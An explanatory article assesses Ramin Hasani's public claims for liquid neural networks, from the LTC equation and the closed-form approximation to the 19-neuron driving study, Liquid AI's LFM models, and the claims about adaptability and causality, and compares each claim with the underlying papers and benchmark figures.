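# Ramin Hasani's public case for liquid neural networks

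## The speaker, the talks and the networks they describe

Liquid neural networks are small artificial neural networks whose neurons follow differential equations, so each neuron's response speed depends on the input. The computer scientist Ramin Hasani co-invented them and is their best-known advocate. In talks and interviews, mostly from 2023 to 2025, he has said they need far less computation than other AI systems, keep adapting after training, capture cause and effect, and stay understandable to their designers. He has also presented them as an alternative to building ever larger transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots.

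Hasani began this work with Mathias Lechner in 2015, as a doctoral student at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien). He received his doctorate in May 2020, according to *Ramin Hasani*, a staff biography from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). CSAIL's director, Daniela Rus, co-advised his dissertation with Radu Grosu of TU Wien and then employed him as a postdoctoral researcher. He later worked as a principal scientist at the investment company Vanguard while keeping an affiliation with CSAIL. In March 2023 he founded Liquid AI with Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini, and he is its chief executive. The company's main products are liquid foundation models, which are general-purpose models for text, images and audio.

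### The appearances

- 5 October 2021, MIT seminar. CBMM's *Liquid Neural Networks* (2021), a captioned recording from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, is the fullest technical version of the case, with equations, experiments and a list of limitations.
- 4 December 2022 (most probably), the TEDxMIT talk "Liquid Neural Networks", with a demonstration of a self-driving car. The Tech's *TEDxMIT holds Fall conference on Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in MIT's student newspaper, lists Hasani among that Sunday's speakers but gives no titles. Hackaday's *liquid neural networks do more with less* (2023), on a site for hardware hobbyists, still called the talk recent on 30 April 2023.
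- 6 December 2022, American public radio. Marketplace's *Solving an old equation brings a new wave of AI* (2022) is a short interview about the mathematics.
- February 2023, a magazine profile. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning* quotes Hasani, Lechner, Rus and several outside researchers. Hasani has said that it filled his inbox with offers from investors.
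- 9 April 2024, podcast. This Week in Startups' *Liquid AI's Ramin Hasani on liquid neural networks, AI advancement* (2024) runs for about an hour and covers the driving demonstration, small devices and the business.
- 23 May 2024, the EmTech Digital conference. The organiser's notice for the half-hour session, MIT Technology Review's *Liquid Neural Networks* (2024), asks whether this could be "the next generation of AI".
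- October 2024, a film for the TED Fellows programme. TED's *How a Worm Could Save Humanity From Bad AI*, recorded that April, turns the technical case into one about safety.
- 16 October 2024, the podcast NatSec Tech. SCSP's *Episode 60* (2024), from a Washington technology-policy group, discusses possible uses ahead of a robotics summit.
- March 2025, the podcast Digital Disruption. Info-Tech Research Group's *Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future of AI* has the most detail on how the project and the company began.
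- 4 July 2026, podcast. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, a conversation of about an hour and three quarters with Nathan Labenz, Hasani qualifies several of his earlier claims.

Written transcripts exist for the seminar, the Marketplace interview (edited), This Week in Startups (in a podcast app), Digital Disruption and The Cognitive Revolution. The Cognitive Revolution transcript is software-generated, and both it and the Digital Disruption transcript garble some names and technical terms.

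### Neurons, parameters and attention

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons. A neuron usually multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and outputs a single number. The weights are parameters, the numbers that training sets. During training, the program makes a prediction, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it (backpropagation), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed.

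Hasani usually counts a network's neurons, while the rest of the field counts parameters. One neuron can have many parameters, and the neuron count is always much smaller.

Networks also differ in how they handle a sequence, such as a sentence or a stream of camera frames. Recurrent networks, which include liquid networks, read one item at a time and carry an internal state forward as memory. Transformers use attention, an operation that compares every item with the others to determine which are relevant to each other. This takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 items and about four million for 2,000, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence's length.

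### Why a worm

The model animal was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that in 2015 it was the only animal whose entire nervous system was known. He said it moved more dexterously than the best robots of the time, despite having so few neurons. According to Quanta Magazine, the worm also finds food, sleeps, mates and learns from experience.

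The worm also had a technical attraction. Neurons in larger animals mostly communicate in spikes, which are all-or-nothing pulses, but the worm's neurons, in Hasani's account, give graded signals that rise and fall smoothly. Backpropagation calculates how the output would change if a parameter changed a little. This calculation gives a usable answer everywhere for a smooth signal but not for a spike, so standard methods could train a network of worm-like neurons directly.

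In *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, the main technical paper on the original design, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) call their model "loosely inspired by biology". They borrow mainly a description of how one cell acts on another through a synapse, the junction between them, so a liquid network is not a simulation of a worm.

### The equation

The description starts from a cell that leaks:

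dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Here x is the neuron's state, a stand-in for the voltage across a cell's membrane, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes over time t. S is the total signal arriving through the synapses. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the neuron responds and decays. With no signal, 37 per cent of the state is left after τ seconds.

An older kind of continuous-time recurrent network lets a neural network supply S directly, and τ never moves. Hasani and colleagues instead wrote the signal as

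S = f(x, I) (A − x)

where I is the input from outside and f is a small neural network with trained parameters. Its output says how strongly the synapses act at that moment, given the input and the states of connected neurons. A, also a trained parameter, is the level towards which a synapse pulls the neuron. The pull weakens as x approaches A, as it does in a real synapse. Putting the second line into the first gives the equation of the liquid time-constant network, or LTC:

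dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

The function f now appears twice. On the right it drives the neuron towards A, much as input drives any neuron. Inside the brackets it adds to the leak, and so it changes how fast the neuron lets go of its old state. The neuron behaves as though its time constant were

τ / (1 + τf)

If a neuron has τ = 1 second and the current input makes f = 0, its effective time constant is 1 second and its state decays towards zero. If the input changes so that f = 4 per second, the effective time constant falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds. The state now moves towards 0.8A and covers 63 per cent of the distance in 0.2 seconds, whereas with f = 0 it would have decayed by only 18 per cent in that time. Training fixed τ, A and the parameters inside f beforehand, so only the input differs between the two cases.

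Mathematically, "liquid" refers to that input-dependent speed. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea under that name. Hasani recalled on Digital Disruption that his professor had preferred to call the networks "regulatory". In public he usually explains the name by saying that the networks remain adaptable after training, which many listeners will hear as a claim about learning.

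The 2020 paper proves that when f is a bounded, rising S-shaped function, a neuron's effective time constant never exceeds τ and never falls below a minimum that depends on the strength of the incoming connections. Input can therefore speed the neuron up but can't make it slower than it is at rest. The neuron's state also stays within fixed limits, however large the input grows. At the MIT seminar, Hasani showed that the speed of neurons in trained networks does vary. He plotted one neuron's speed against the steering angle of a self-driving car, and the neuron ran at different speeds in left and right turns, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

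### Why the solver is slow

The equation gives only the rate of change at each moment. To find the state half a second from now, a computer normally runs a numerical solver, which divides the interval into short steps. At each step, the solver calculates the rate of change and uses it to update the state.

With f = 4 and τ = 1, the example becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4A. Starting from x = 0, the true state after half a second is about 0.73A. The simplest solver gives 2A if it takes a single half-second step. Its next two steps give −A and 3.5A, and the swings keep growing. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same solver settles down, but it needs five evaluations of f to cover the half second. In such systems, which mathematicians call stiff, neurons that react quickly force small steps on the whole network, even while their neighbours barely change.

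Hasani and colleagues found common off-the-shelf solvers unsuitable for this reason and wrote their own stable solver, whose values cannot grow without limit. In the example, it reaches 0.57A in one half-second step and 0.64A in two quarter-second steps. It too needs several steps to be accurate, and the network must run all of them for every item in the input. During training, backpropagation must also keep each step in memory and work back through it.

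At the seminar, Hasani listed longer training and running times among the method's limitations. Lechner told Quanta Magazine that the network that used 19 liquid neurons to steer a car "was really slow."

### The formula of 2022

If the equation had a closed-form solution, a formula giving x at any time t in one calculation, the solver would be unnecessary. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, derived an approximate one for the simplest case, a single neuron with one input signal and no connection back to itself:

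x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A) · exp(−[1/τ + f(I)] t) · f(−I) + A

where x₀ is the starting state and exp is the exponential function. Two simplifications stand behind it.

The first alters the equation by multiplying A by 1/τ + f in the proof, rather than by f alone, which makes the algebra symmetrical. The neuron then approaches A whatever the input, and the input affects only how fast. In the worked example, it would settle at A instead of 0.8A, and with f = 0 it would rise to A instead of decaying to zero. The paper acknowledges that this "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics" but reports that the effect was marginal in numerical tests.

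The second simplification removes the need to track past inputs. The altered equation has an exact solution, but it contains an integral, a running total of f over every input since the start. No general formula gives that total for an arbitrary signal, such as a camera feed. Hasani and colleagues replaced it with an expression that uses only the present input. They proved that the resulting error is at most the initial gap between x₀ and A, a bound that shrinks exponentially with time. They also showed that the bound can't be improved much, because an input can stay low for almost the whole interval and jump at the last instant. The formula then treats the neuron as if the strong input had been there all along.

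The paper's direct test of how much this matters in practice is encouraging, but it covers only one network on one task. The researchers took the trained 19-neuron driving network, copied its parameters into the formula and replayed recorded drives. The formula's output neuron followed the solver's version with a mean squared error of 0.006. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a rival architecture, notes that the approximation gets worse when the nonlinear term is large relative to the plain leak. The proof is consistent with this, since its guarantee tightens only as fast as the plain leak 1/τ allows.

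The network that people actually train, the closed-form continuous-time network or CfC, moves a further step away from the equation. The exponential made training difficult because it fades so quickly, so the researchers swapped it for a gentler S-shaped curve σ, and put trained networks in place of the remaining constants:

x(t) = σ(−f t) · g + [1 − σ(−f t)] · h

Here f, g and h are three small networks that share their first layers, and each takes the current input and state. The new state is a blend of g and h. When f is positive, the blend shifts from g towards h over time, at a rate set by f. The input therefore still controls how fast the state changes, which is the liquid property, and one evaluation replaces the solver's many steps.

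On one benchmark, predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, the CfC had a slightly lower error than the LTC (0.643 against 0.662), and one pass through the training data took 0.08 minutes instead of 0.78. The CfC variant closest to the derived formula had a clearly higher error, 0.948. On another benchmark, recognising people's activities from phone sensors, that variant beat the standard CfC by about two percentage points. The case for the CfC therefore rests on its performance, because its form is based on the LTC equation but doesn't solve it.

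### Was an equation from 1907 solved?

On The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani discussed a type of equation that he traced to 1907 and the French scientist Louis Lapicque, and said, "Really, for the first time, we actually solved that." He had told Marketplace much the same in December 2022. MIT EECS's news release, *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, says there "hasn't been a known solution since 1907".

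The wording of the 2022 paper is more careful. Its abstract describes a "tightly bounded approximation of the solution of an integral", and its theorem covers the single-neuron case above. Rus refers to a "closed form approximation" in the news release that contains the 1907 line, and Quanta described an approximate solution that was good enough to use.

The date is misleading as well. The 2020 paper credits Lapicque with the leaky-cell equation, the first one above. That equation is linear, and for a known signal S students solve it with a textbook method that the 2022 proof also uses for its first step. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear synapse, for which the 2020 paper cites work from the 1990s. Hasani also mentions Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose mid-century model of the nerve impulse won a Nobel Prize. The theorem does not cover their model, which is a system of four coupled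 nonlinear equations.

His account to Marketplace of how he made the discovery is closer to the paper. Stuck on the problem in 2019, he wondered on the way home whether making an assumption would help. He walked back to the office, wrote out a formula and found that it matched the simulated equation. That describes a good approximation, checked by experiment. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), describes the CfC as an approximation and credits Cantini and colleagues with a later, exact closed-form formulation of the LTC, which a recursive algorithm computes to any desired precision.

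## Small networks and the alternative to scaling transformers

The best-known claim for liquid networks is that 19 neurons can drive a car. Hasani repeated it on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, adding that 12 could park one and 30 could fly a drone. The 19-neuron figure comes from *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), which addressed one part of driving, keeping a car in its lane by turning camera images into steering commands.

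### The driving study of 2020

The system has two parts, which the researchers trained together. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, scans each camera frame with small filters and reduces it to 32 features. A neural circuit policy, a sparsely wired, worm-inspired network of liquid neurons, then converts those features into a steering command. The count of 19 neurons covers only this second part, where 253 synapses connect the neurons to the features, to each other and to the output. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the researchers trained the system on many hours of video of people driving around Boston, paired with how they steered.

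Lechner and colleagues compared the system with a purely convolutional network and five kinds of recurrent network, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used design from 1997 in which trained gates control what the memory keeps. In the first test, each network predicted the human driver's steering on recordings from public roads, without controlling a car. The researchers averaged the results over ten splits of the data. The errors were comparable across the main designs, and the LSTM did best.

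The second test used a real car on a private track, which was narrower than a public road and had no lane markings. None of the networks trained on public roads, including the liquid one, drove well there. The researchers therefore recorded a person driving the track and trained every network again on those recordings alone, so the 19-neuron network drove the car on the same track its training data came from.

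The researchers then added increasing amounts of random noise to the camera images and counted crashes. The LSTM, which had won the first test, no longer drove properly with the noise added. Lechner said in the press release that the noise became "an insurmountable problem" for the other deep networks, while the neural circuit policy resisted it. This is the study's strongest result, but the researchers had not tuned the LSTM to withstand noise. They chose each network's training settings by its performance on the public-road recordings, without an exhaustive search, and wrote that a systematic search could presumably improve the results.

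### What the number 19 leaves out

On The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani said that multiplying the early networks' neuron counts by seven gives roughly their parameter counts. For the 19-neuron driving network, that gives 19 × 7 = 133 parameters. This is too low even for the steering part, because its 253 synapses need at least one trained parameter each.

In 2020, Lechner put the whole system at 75,000 trainable parameters, including the part that reads the camera image. The team repeated the lane-keeping experiment with a different camera network for the 2022 paper on the closed-form network (CfC), and published a full breakdown of the parameters.

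| Network | Parameters in the steering part | Parameters in the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Purely convolutional | no separate part | 2,124,901 |
| LSTM | 33,089 | 259,733 |
| Neural circuit policy | 6,495 | 233,139 |
| CfC | 4,184 | 230,828 |

The three recurrent systems share a camera network of 226,644 parameters, which makes up 97 per cent of the neural circuit policy's total. Replacing the LSTM with liquid neurons cuts the steering part to a fifth of its size, but the whole system shrinks by only 10 per cent. The neural circuit policy is also nine times smaller than the purely convolutional system, but most of that reduction has little to do with liquid neurons, since the LSTM system is eight times smaller too. All the networks in this experiment, whatever their size, completed the one-kilometre test road at 30 kilometres an hour.

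Reports from 2020 give much larger ratios. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) states that the whole liquid system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and that its steering part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's. The ratios fell in 2022 because the team changed both the liquid networks and the networks they were compared with, so neither set of ratios measures a fixed advantage of liquid neurons.

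A steering part with a few thousand parameters is still tiny, and Hasani said that even much larger liquid networks fit into files of 1 to 25 megabytes and run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Nearly the whole system can be that small if its data, such as readings from a few sensors, don't need a large network to interpret them first. Camera images do need one, so a system that drives from them can't be that small.

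Early commentators mostly accepted the small neuron count at face value. In MIT CSAIL's press release, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, praised "very small models that can handle complex tasks." Hackaday reported in 2023 that the car steered well with only 19 neurons, "profoundly fewer" than readers would expect, but did not mention the parameters in the camera network.

### An independent comparison

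Three researchers in Thailand and Myanmar with no part in developing liquid networks tested the CfC against the LSTM on four tasks. Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, used digits filmed by an event camera (which records changes in brightness instead of full frames), sketches stored as pen strokes, images of handwritten lines, and hospital records for predicting sepsis. The first three gave these results:

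| Task and measure | CfC | LSTM | Approximate parameters, CfC / LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-camera digits, accuracy | 99.38% | 99.13% | 2.7 million / 4.5 million |
| Sketches, accuracy | 95.77% | 97.01% | 0.8 million / 1.1 million |
| Handwriting, character errors | 12.37% | 10.90% | 6.2 million / 11.1 million |

The CfC came close to the LSTM with fewer parameters, which supports a modest version of the efficiency claim. The handwriting row overstates the saving, because the parameter count there is for an LSTM with twice as many units that read each line in both directions. Thu and colleagues say the CfC had the lower handwriting error, but their figures show it was higher. They also ran each configuration only once. In a separate experiment on the same digits, the LSTM scored 98.63 per cent, half a point below its figure in the table, so the quarter-point gap between the two networks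 could easily be chance.

On the sepsis task, the larger CfC raised 2 false alarms and the LSTM 151. But the CfC caught only 10 per cent of cases, against the LSTM's 22 per cent. It was also the bigger network this time, with about 150,000 parameters to the LSTM's 100,000. A stricter alarm threshold would have cut the LSTM's false alarms too, because it would have raised fewer alarms overall, and the comparison doesn't show how the two networks would do at the same detection rate.

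The CfC's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers deleted parts of the input after training. With 30 per cent of the digit data missing, the CfC got 91.8 per cent right and the LSTM 77.5 per cent. Results on the sketches were less consistent. The LSTM was ahead with 30 per cent missing (74.3 against 68.8), and the CfC was ahead with 70 per cent missing (22.5 against 18.4). Thu and colleagues left tests on low-power devices, where efficiency would matter most, for future work.

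### From steering to language

Hasani's case for liquid networks soon went beyond cars and sensors. In 2023 the Boston Globe carried the promise of "the same capabilities with a much smaller representation", and by 2025 he was describing transformers as an unsustainable foundation for AI. A Hackaday writer drew a similar conclusion from the driving demonstration, noting that accuracy normally improves with larger models, "which is to say, more neurons", and suggesting that liquid networks "may break this law".

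Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its parameters, training data and computation grow. Lane keeping could not have shown that liquid networks break these laws, because it is a narrow task that a small network can do well and a larger one may do little better. To break them, liquid networks would have to match much larger models on a task where size normally helps, such as language.

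The 2022 paper offers a little evidence on both sides. On the walking-robot benchmark, the CfC also beat a transformer (0.643 against 0.761) and took a tenth of the time per training pass. It was less impressive at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, a task where guessing gets about half right. The original LTC scored 61.8 per cent, the CfC 85.9 and an ordinary LSTM 87.3. A CfC with an added memory cell reached 88.3. The researchers allowed no pretraining on other text, so they left transformers out of this comparison.

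In that paper, they advised using transformers for language modelling, where data and computing power are plentiful. They recommended the CfC for a much narrower role than an alternative foundation for AI: irregular or limited data, small devices, and cases where people need to interpret the network.

### Why liquid networks are hard to scale

On The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani gave two accounts of how far liquid networks can scale, and only the second fits the mathematics. Early in the conversation, he said that the closed-form solution removed the need for a solver, so he could now have "billions of neurons". When the host, Nathan Labenz, later asked how far the original approach had got, Hasani said hundreds of thousands of neurons, "maybe" one to ten million, and added that even the closed-form version "would be limited" because it still has to process its input in sequence.

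Modern chips are fast because they do many calculations at once. A transformer in training can work on all the items of a text together. A recurrent network normally can't, because each state depends on the one before, but there is a way round this if the update is linear:

x₁ = a₁x₀ + b₁

Here x₀ is the old state, x₁ is the new one, and a₁ and b₁ depend only on the input. Adding the next step gives

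x₂ = a₂a₁x₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4 and so on simultaneously, then merge the results in pairs, and get through 1,000 items in ten rounds. Computer scientists call this a parallel scan. State-space models, a family of recurrent networks that many researchers have proposed as a replacement for attention, are linear for this reason.

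In a CfC, the small networks that compute the new state take the old state as an input and pass it through nonlinear functions. Two such steps can't be combined into one step of the same form, so the network can't process item 1,000 until it has processed item 999. The 2022 formula removed the solver's many small steps within each item, but the network still has to process the items in order. Hasani said that his company and others are looking for faster ways to run such sequences. He thinks the nonlinearity is worth keeping because it lets a small network represent more complicated relationships.

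### What Liquid AI built instead

Liquid AI's founding team included specialists in several rival architectures, among them Jimmy Smith, who had brought the parallel scan to state-space models. Hasani said that at other labs a few influential people, whom he calls "the Avengers of the architectures", choose which architecture to use from personal experience. Liquid AI used an automated search instead.

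As he described it, the search drew on about 50 to 100 operations, including forms of attention, convolution and recurrence, as well as gated blocks derived from the liquid research. It combined these into candidate models and improved them by an evolutionary method. It measured the models' memory use and speed on the target hardware, and their quality on about 100 practical tasks. For the LFM2 generation of liquid foundation models, the target hardware was the processors of one phone and one laptop.

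The search settled on a hybrid that uses gated short convolutions in most layers and attention in a small minority. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), "a minimal hybrid suffices" within the speed and memory limits of such devices, and adding state-space operators did not bring enough benefit to justify them.

A gated short convolution in LFM2 mixes each item with the two before it. In simplified form, the output for item k is

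zₖ = cₖ (w₀bₖhₖ + w₁bₖ₋₁hₖ₋₁ + w₂bₖ₋₂hₖ₋₂)

where h is the item's current representation and the three weights w are fixed after training. The gates b and c are numbers that the network computes from the input, and they turn parts of the signal up or down. For 1,000 items this takes about 3,000 small mixing operations, where attention needs about a million comparisons. It can also process all items at once, since no output depends on an earlier output of the same layer.

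LFM2 has no differential equation and no time constant, so it is not a liquid neural network in the sense of the earlier papers. Hasani sees its gate as the link to those networks. In both designs the input changes how the network processes it, and he said that Liquid-S4, a paper from his group, brought this idea to state-space models about a year and a half before Mamba, which popularized it. The lineage is real, but the idea isn't unique to liquid networks. LSTMs have had input-dependent gates since the 1990s, and Hasani himself pointed out that attention also depends on the input.

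### Structure for small models, attention for large ones

By July 2026 Hasani had a more qualified view of transformers. "Scaling laws define architecture," he said on The Cognitive Revolution, meaning that the best design depends on the size of the model. Gates, recurrence and convolutions build assumptions about the data into a network, which helps a small model, especially one with a narrow task or little training data. As models grow, these assumptions hinder them, and he expects the largest to do best with plain, unstructured operations such as attention, which he called "a brilliant architecture". He conceded that attention's quadratic cost might be necessary at that scale.

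He said alternatives can do better at up to 100 billion parameters, or perhaps a trillion. His company's own experiments ran from 10 million to 72 billion, so the upper part of that range is an extrapolation. He also named exceptions to the pattern, including DNA sequences, which can be so long that attention requires too much computation at any model size, and audio cleanup, where recurrent networks remain strong. He thought the original liquid networks were still useful where an answer must come within microseconds or where the data come from a physical process, such as a chemical reaction in a factory.

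This position is defensible, and much more modest than calling transformers unsustainable. Under it, liquid-style designs help get more out of phones, cars and laptops, while the most capable systems continue to use attention. The company's business has developed along the same lines. Hasani reported that its models were downloaded more than a million times a week, that the online-shopping company Shopify used them in production, and that the company had a contract with Mercedes-Benz for a 600-megabyte voice model that runs inside the car.

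### The models of October 2026

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduced the largest model of the LFM2.5 generation, which keeps the mix of gated convolutions and attention. The model has 24 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). It does this with a technique called mixture of experts, which divides parts of the network into many blocks and activates a few at a time. The company compared the model with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 50 per cent more parameters, both in total and per token.

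| Benchmark | Area | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | agent tasks | 27.69 | 8.72 |
| LiveClaw | agent tasks | 48.09 | 38.19 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 74.69 | 64.21 |
| BFCLv4 | calling software tools | 65.01 | 65.00 |
| WebArena Verified | using websites | 26.75 | 37.62 |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 74.42 | 83.69 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 51.00 | 66.20 |

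Across the 16 benchmarks that Liquid AI published, each model leads on eight. The smaller model does better at following instructions and on most of the tool-use tests, while the larger one does better on knowledge and programming. This is a good result for a model a third smaller, but it falls short of "the same capabilities".

The Liquid model produces 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max laptop chip, and the company says it runs up to 1.7 times as fast as comparable mixture-of-experts models. The company attributes this to the model's 2 billion active parameters. That alone could make it about 1.5 times as fast as a rival with 3 billion, and the convolutions would then account for a fairly small share of the speedup.

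Two weeks later the company released a new generation with a different balance of convolution and attention. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, of which 13 are gated convolutions and 11 use attention. Six of the attention layers compare each token with the whole text, and the other five compare it only with tokens in a 256-token window. For a text of 8,000 tokens, a full attention layer makes about 64 million comparisons and a windowed one about 2 million. The convolutions now span seven tokens, so each convolution layer needs about 56,000 mixing operations for the same text.

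LFM3-1.7B averages 49.4 over Liquid AI's benchmarks, ahead of the 47.2 of Qwen3.5-9B, which is more than five times its size. Qwen3.5-9B still scores higher on science questions (80.4 against 63.4) and on repairing software (51.2 against 43.4). LFM3-1.7B also outscores the company's LFM2.5-2.6B with 35 per cent fewer parameters. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the architecture, because the company changed the training data and methods at the same time.

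Gated convolutions make up 54 per cent of the network in LFM3, down from the 70 to 80 per cent Hasani gave for the previous generation. Liquid AI had widened its search to 14 combinations of devices and software, and sought more capability per parameter and faster processing of long texts. It tried replacing some of the convolutions with several other operations, and windowed attention gave the best trade-off between quality and speed.

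## Adapting after training and learning causes

When Hasani says liquid networks stay adaptable after training, he means their neurons respond faster or slower depending on the input. Many listeners have understood him to mean that the networks keep learning. Others use "adaptable" to mean that a network performs well under distribution shift, that is, in conditions absent from its training data.

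### Rain on the windscreen

On The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani gave the example of a self-driving car that encounters rain. Raindrops on the camera change the image but not the road or the correct steering command.

In a liquid network, the changed pixels alter f and therefore each neuron's effective time constant, but the trained parameters don't change. If the same drops fell a week later and the network were in the same internal state, it would respond the same way, no matter how much rain it had driven through in between.

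A continual learner would treat the drive in the rain as new training data. It would compare its steering with some standard of good steering and adjust its parameters, so it would drive through the next storm with a slightly different network.

Researchers can measure performance under distribution shift by training a network on dry days only, then counting how often the car stays in its lane in the rain. A good score doesn't show why the network did well. The cause could be the neurons' variable speed, a camera network that is unaffected by raindrops, or noise that the researchers added to the training images.

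Hasani's explanation is that liquid neurons apply low-pass filtering, which smooths out fast fluctuations and keeps slow ones. But a neuron with a fixed time constant does this too. If that constant is 1 second and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the neuron moves only 3 per cent of the way towards a new level during one frame, so a raindrop visible in a single frame barely affects it. If the input shortens the effective time constant to 0.2 seconds, the neuron moves 15 per cent of the way and filters less. The variable speed therefore helps filter rain only if f stays low when drops appear, and the equation does not guarantee this for a network trained on dry roads.

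### How listeners understood "adaptable"

The misunderstanding began early, with MIT News' *"Liquid" machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (2021), which described a network that "learns on the job, not just during its training phase". TechCrunch repeated the phrase. The MIT article also reported that Hasani had allowed the network's parameters to change over time. This is defensible in the language of differential equations, where the changing coefficient of x can be called a parameter, but parameters in the machine-learning sense don't change.

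The episode page of This Week in Startups contrasts systems like GPT-4, which are "fixed after training", with liquid networks that "can continue to adapt and learn from incoming inputs". Yet GPT-4 also has fixed parameters and a response that varies with the input.

Hasani's colleagues used similar language. Science News Explores' *The brain of a tiny worm inspired a new type of AI* quotes Rus saying that most models stay "frozen" after training, while liquid networks can "learn and adapt based on the inputs they see." On a panel that Forbes published, another colleague linked the name to adapting to "brand new domains that we've never been trained on before," that is, to distribution shift.

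In July 2026, Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that liquid networks are "not continual learning systems". He said that a continual learner keeps re-tuning its parameters as it receives new data, whereas a liquid network's parameters are fixed, as in any other neural network. The 2020 driving study supports him, since its liquid network needed retraining before it could drive the private track well.

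Kanaka Rajan, a computational neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School who had no part in the work, told Science News Explores that Hasani's approach was "a significant step towards more realistic AI", but that great adaptability "might complicate efforts to understand and control" a model's behaviour. Her concern would be most serious for a network that rewrote its own parameters, because earlier safety test results would no longer apply to the current system. If the parameters are fixed, engineers can test the same network they deploy. They still have to test it on whole sequences, as with any recurrent network, because its response to one image depends on the images before it.

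### What it means to learn a cause

A statistical model predicts what will happen if things go on as before, while a causal model also predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to change something. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. A model that has learned only the correlation would predict a storm in both cases.

The same problem arises when a network learns by imitation. Suppose a pilot flies a drone to a red chair, and the chair stands beside the same pine in every recording. A network that steers towards the pine fits the recordings as well as one that steers towards the chair. Moving the chair is an intervention that shows which network has learned the cause of the pilot's steering.

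Hasani claimed that liquid networks solve this problem. At the MIT seminar recorded by CBMM, he said that they "can capture the true causal structure of the data" and can therefore work outside their training distribution. In *These neural networks know what they're doing*, an MIT news office article, Zewe (2021) quotes him as saying the results "show how causality can emerge from the choice of a neural network".

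MIT CSAIL's copy of that article quotes Rus on the networks' "causality properties". She later made a stronger claim in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme: "We can also prove that our liquid networks are causal". She added that a drone trained in the woods could fly in a city because the solution was "provably causal".

### The argument of 2021

*Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof, which starts from a standard theorem about differential equations. If the rate of change is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state can alter the rate only by a proportionately small amount, then each starting state has exactly one future. The present state therefore determines the next one, which Vorbach and colleagues regard as a basic causal structure.

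They then argue that determinism is not enough. A general neural differential equation, which they write as dx/dt = f(x, t), has no term for outside input and so can't represent an outside intervention. The preprint put this more bluntly, under the heading "Neural ODEs are not causal models", while the published version says that such equations do capture causation over time.

Their standard for a better model comes from neuroscience. Karl Friston and colleagues introduced dynamic causal models in 2003, and researchers use them to study how brain regions influence one another. In a simple version,

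dx/dt = (K + I·B) x + C·I

where x is the activity of the regions and I is an input, such as a flash of light. K holds the fixed influences between regions, C is the direct effect of the input, and B describes how the input changes the influences themselves. Vorbach and colleagues call an effect through C an external intervention and an effect through B an internal one.

The equation of the liquid time-constant network (LTC) can take the same form. For one neuron with no feedback, and with f simply proportional to the input (f = wI), it becomes

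dx/dt = (−1/τ − wI) x + wA·I

so K is −1/τ, B is −w and C is wA. In a real network f is a curve and also depends on the neurons' states, which makes the match approximate. Vorbach and colleagues calculate B and C for a common S-shaped function and show that they depend on the network's weights and on A. They conclude that an LTC forms a dynamic causal model if f is Lipschitz continuous. At the seminar, Hasani added that f must be bounded and τ positive.

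Because the solution is unique, a solver can retrace the network's path backwards from its end state, which is one way to do backpropagation. From this, Vorbach and colleagues infer that training helps the network learn the causal mapping in its data. They offer no theorem for this last step, and the public claim depends on it.

### What the form leaves open

B and C describe how an input affects the network's own state, not what made the pilot steer. The result holds for any weights, so an untrained network with random weights counts as a dynamic causal model, as does the network that steers towards the pine. The paper's own definition of causal learning is stricter because it requires the learner to identify how each variable depends on its causes. The proof doesn't identify these dependencies for the target, the scenery and the pilot.

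The test also excludes very little. Take the older continuous-time network, whose time constant never changes, and give it an input:

dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(vx + wI + b)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function, and v, w and b are trained parameters. This equation also has a unique solution. If f is the tanh term, the input's direct effect is w(1 − f²), and its effect on the neuron's coupling to itself is −2vwf(1 − f²). Neither is zero in general, so this network passes the same test without being liquid. The general neural differential equation fails it only because the paper writes that equation without an input.

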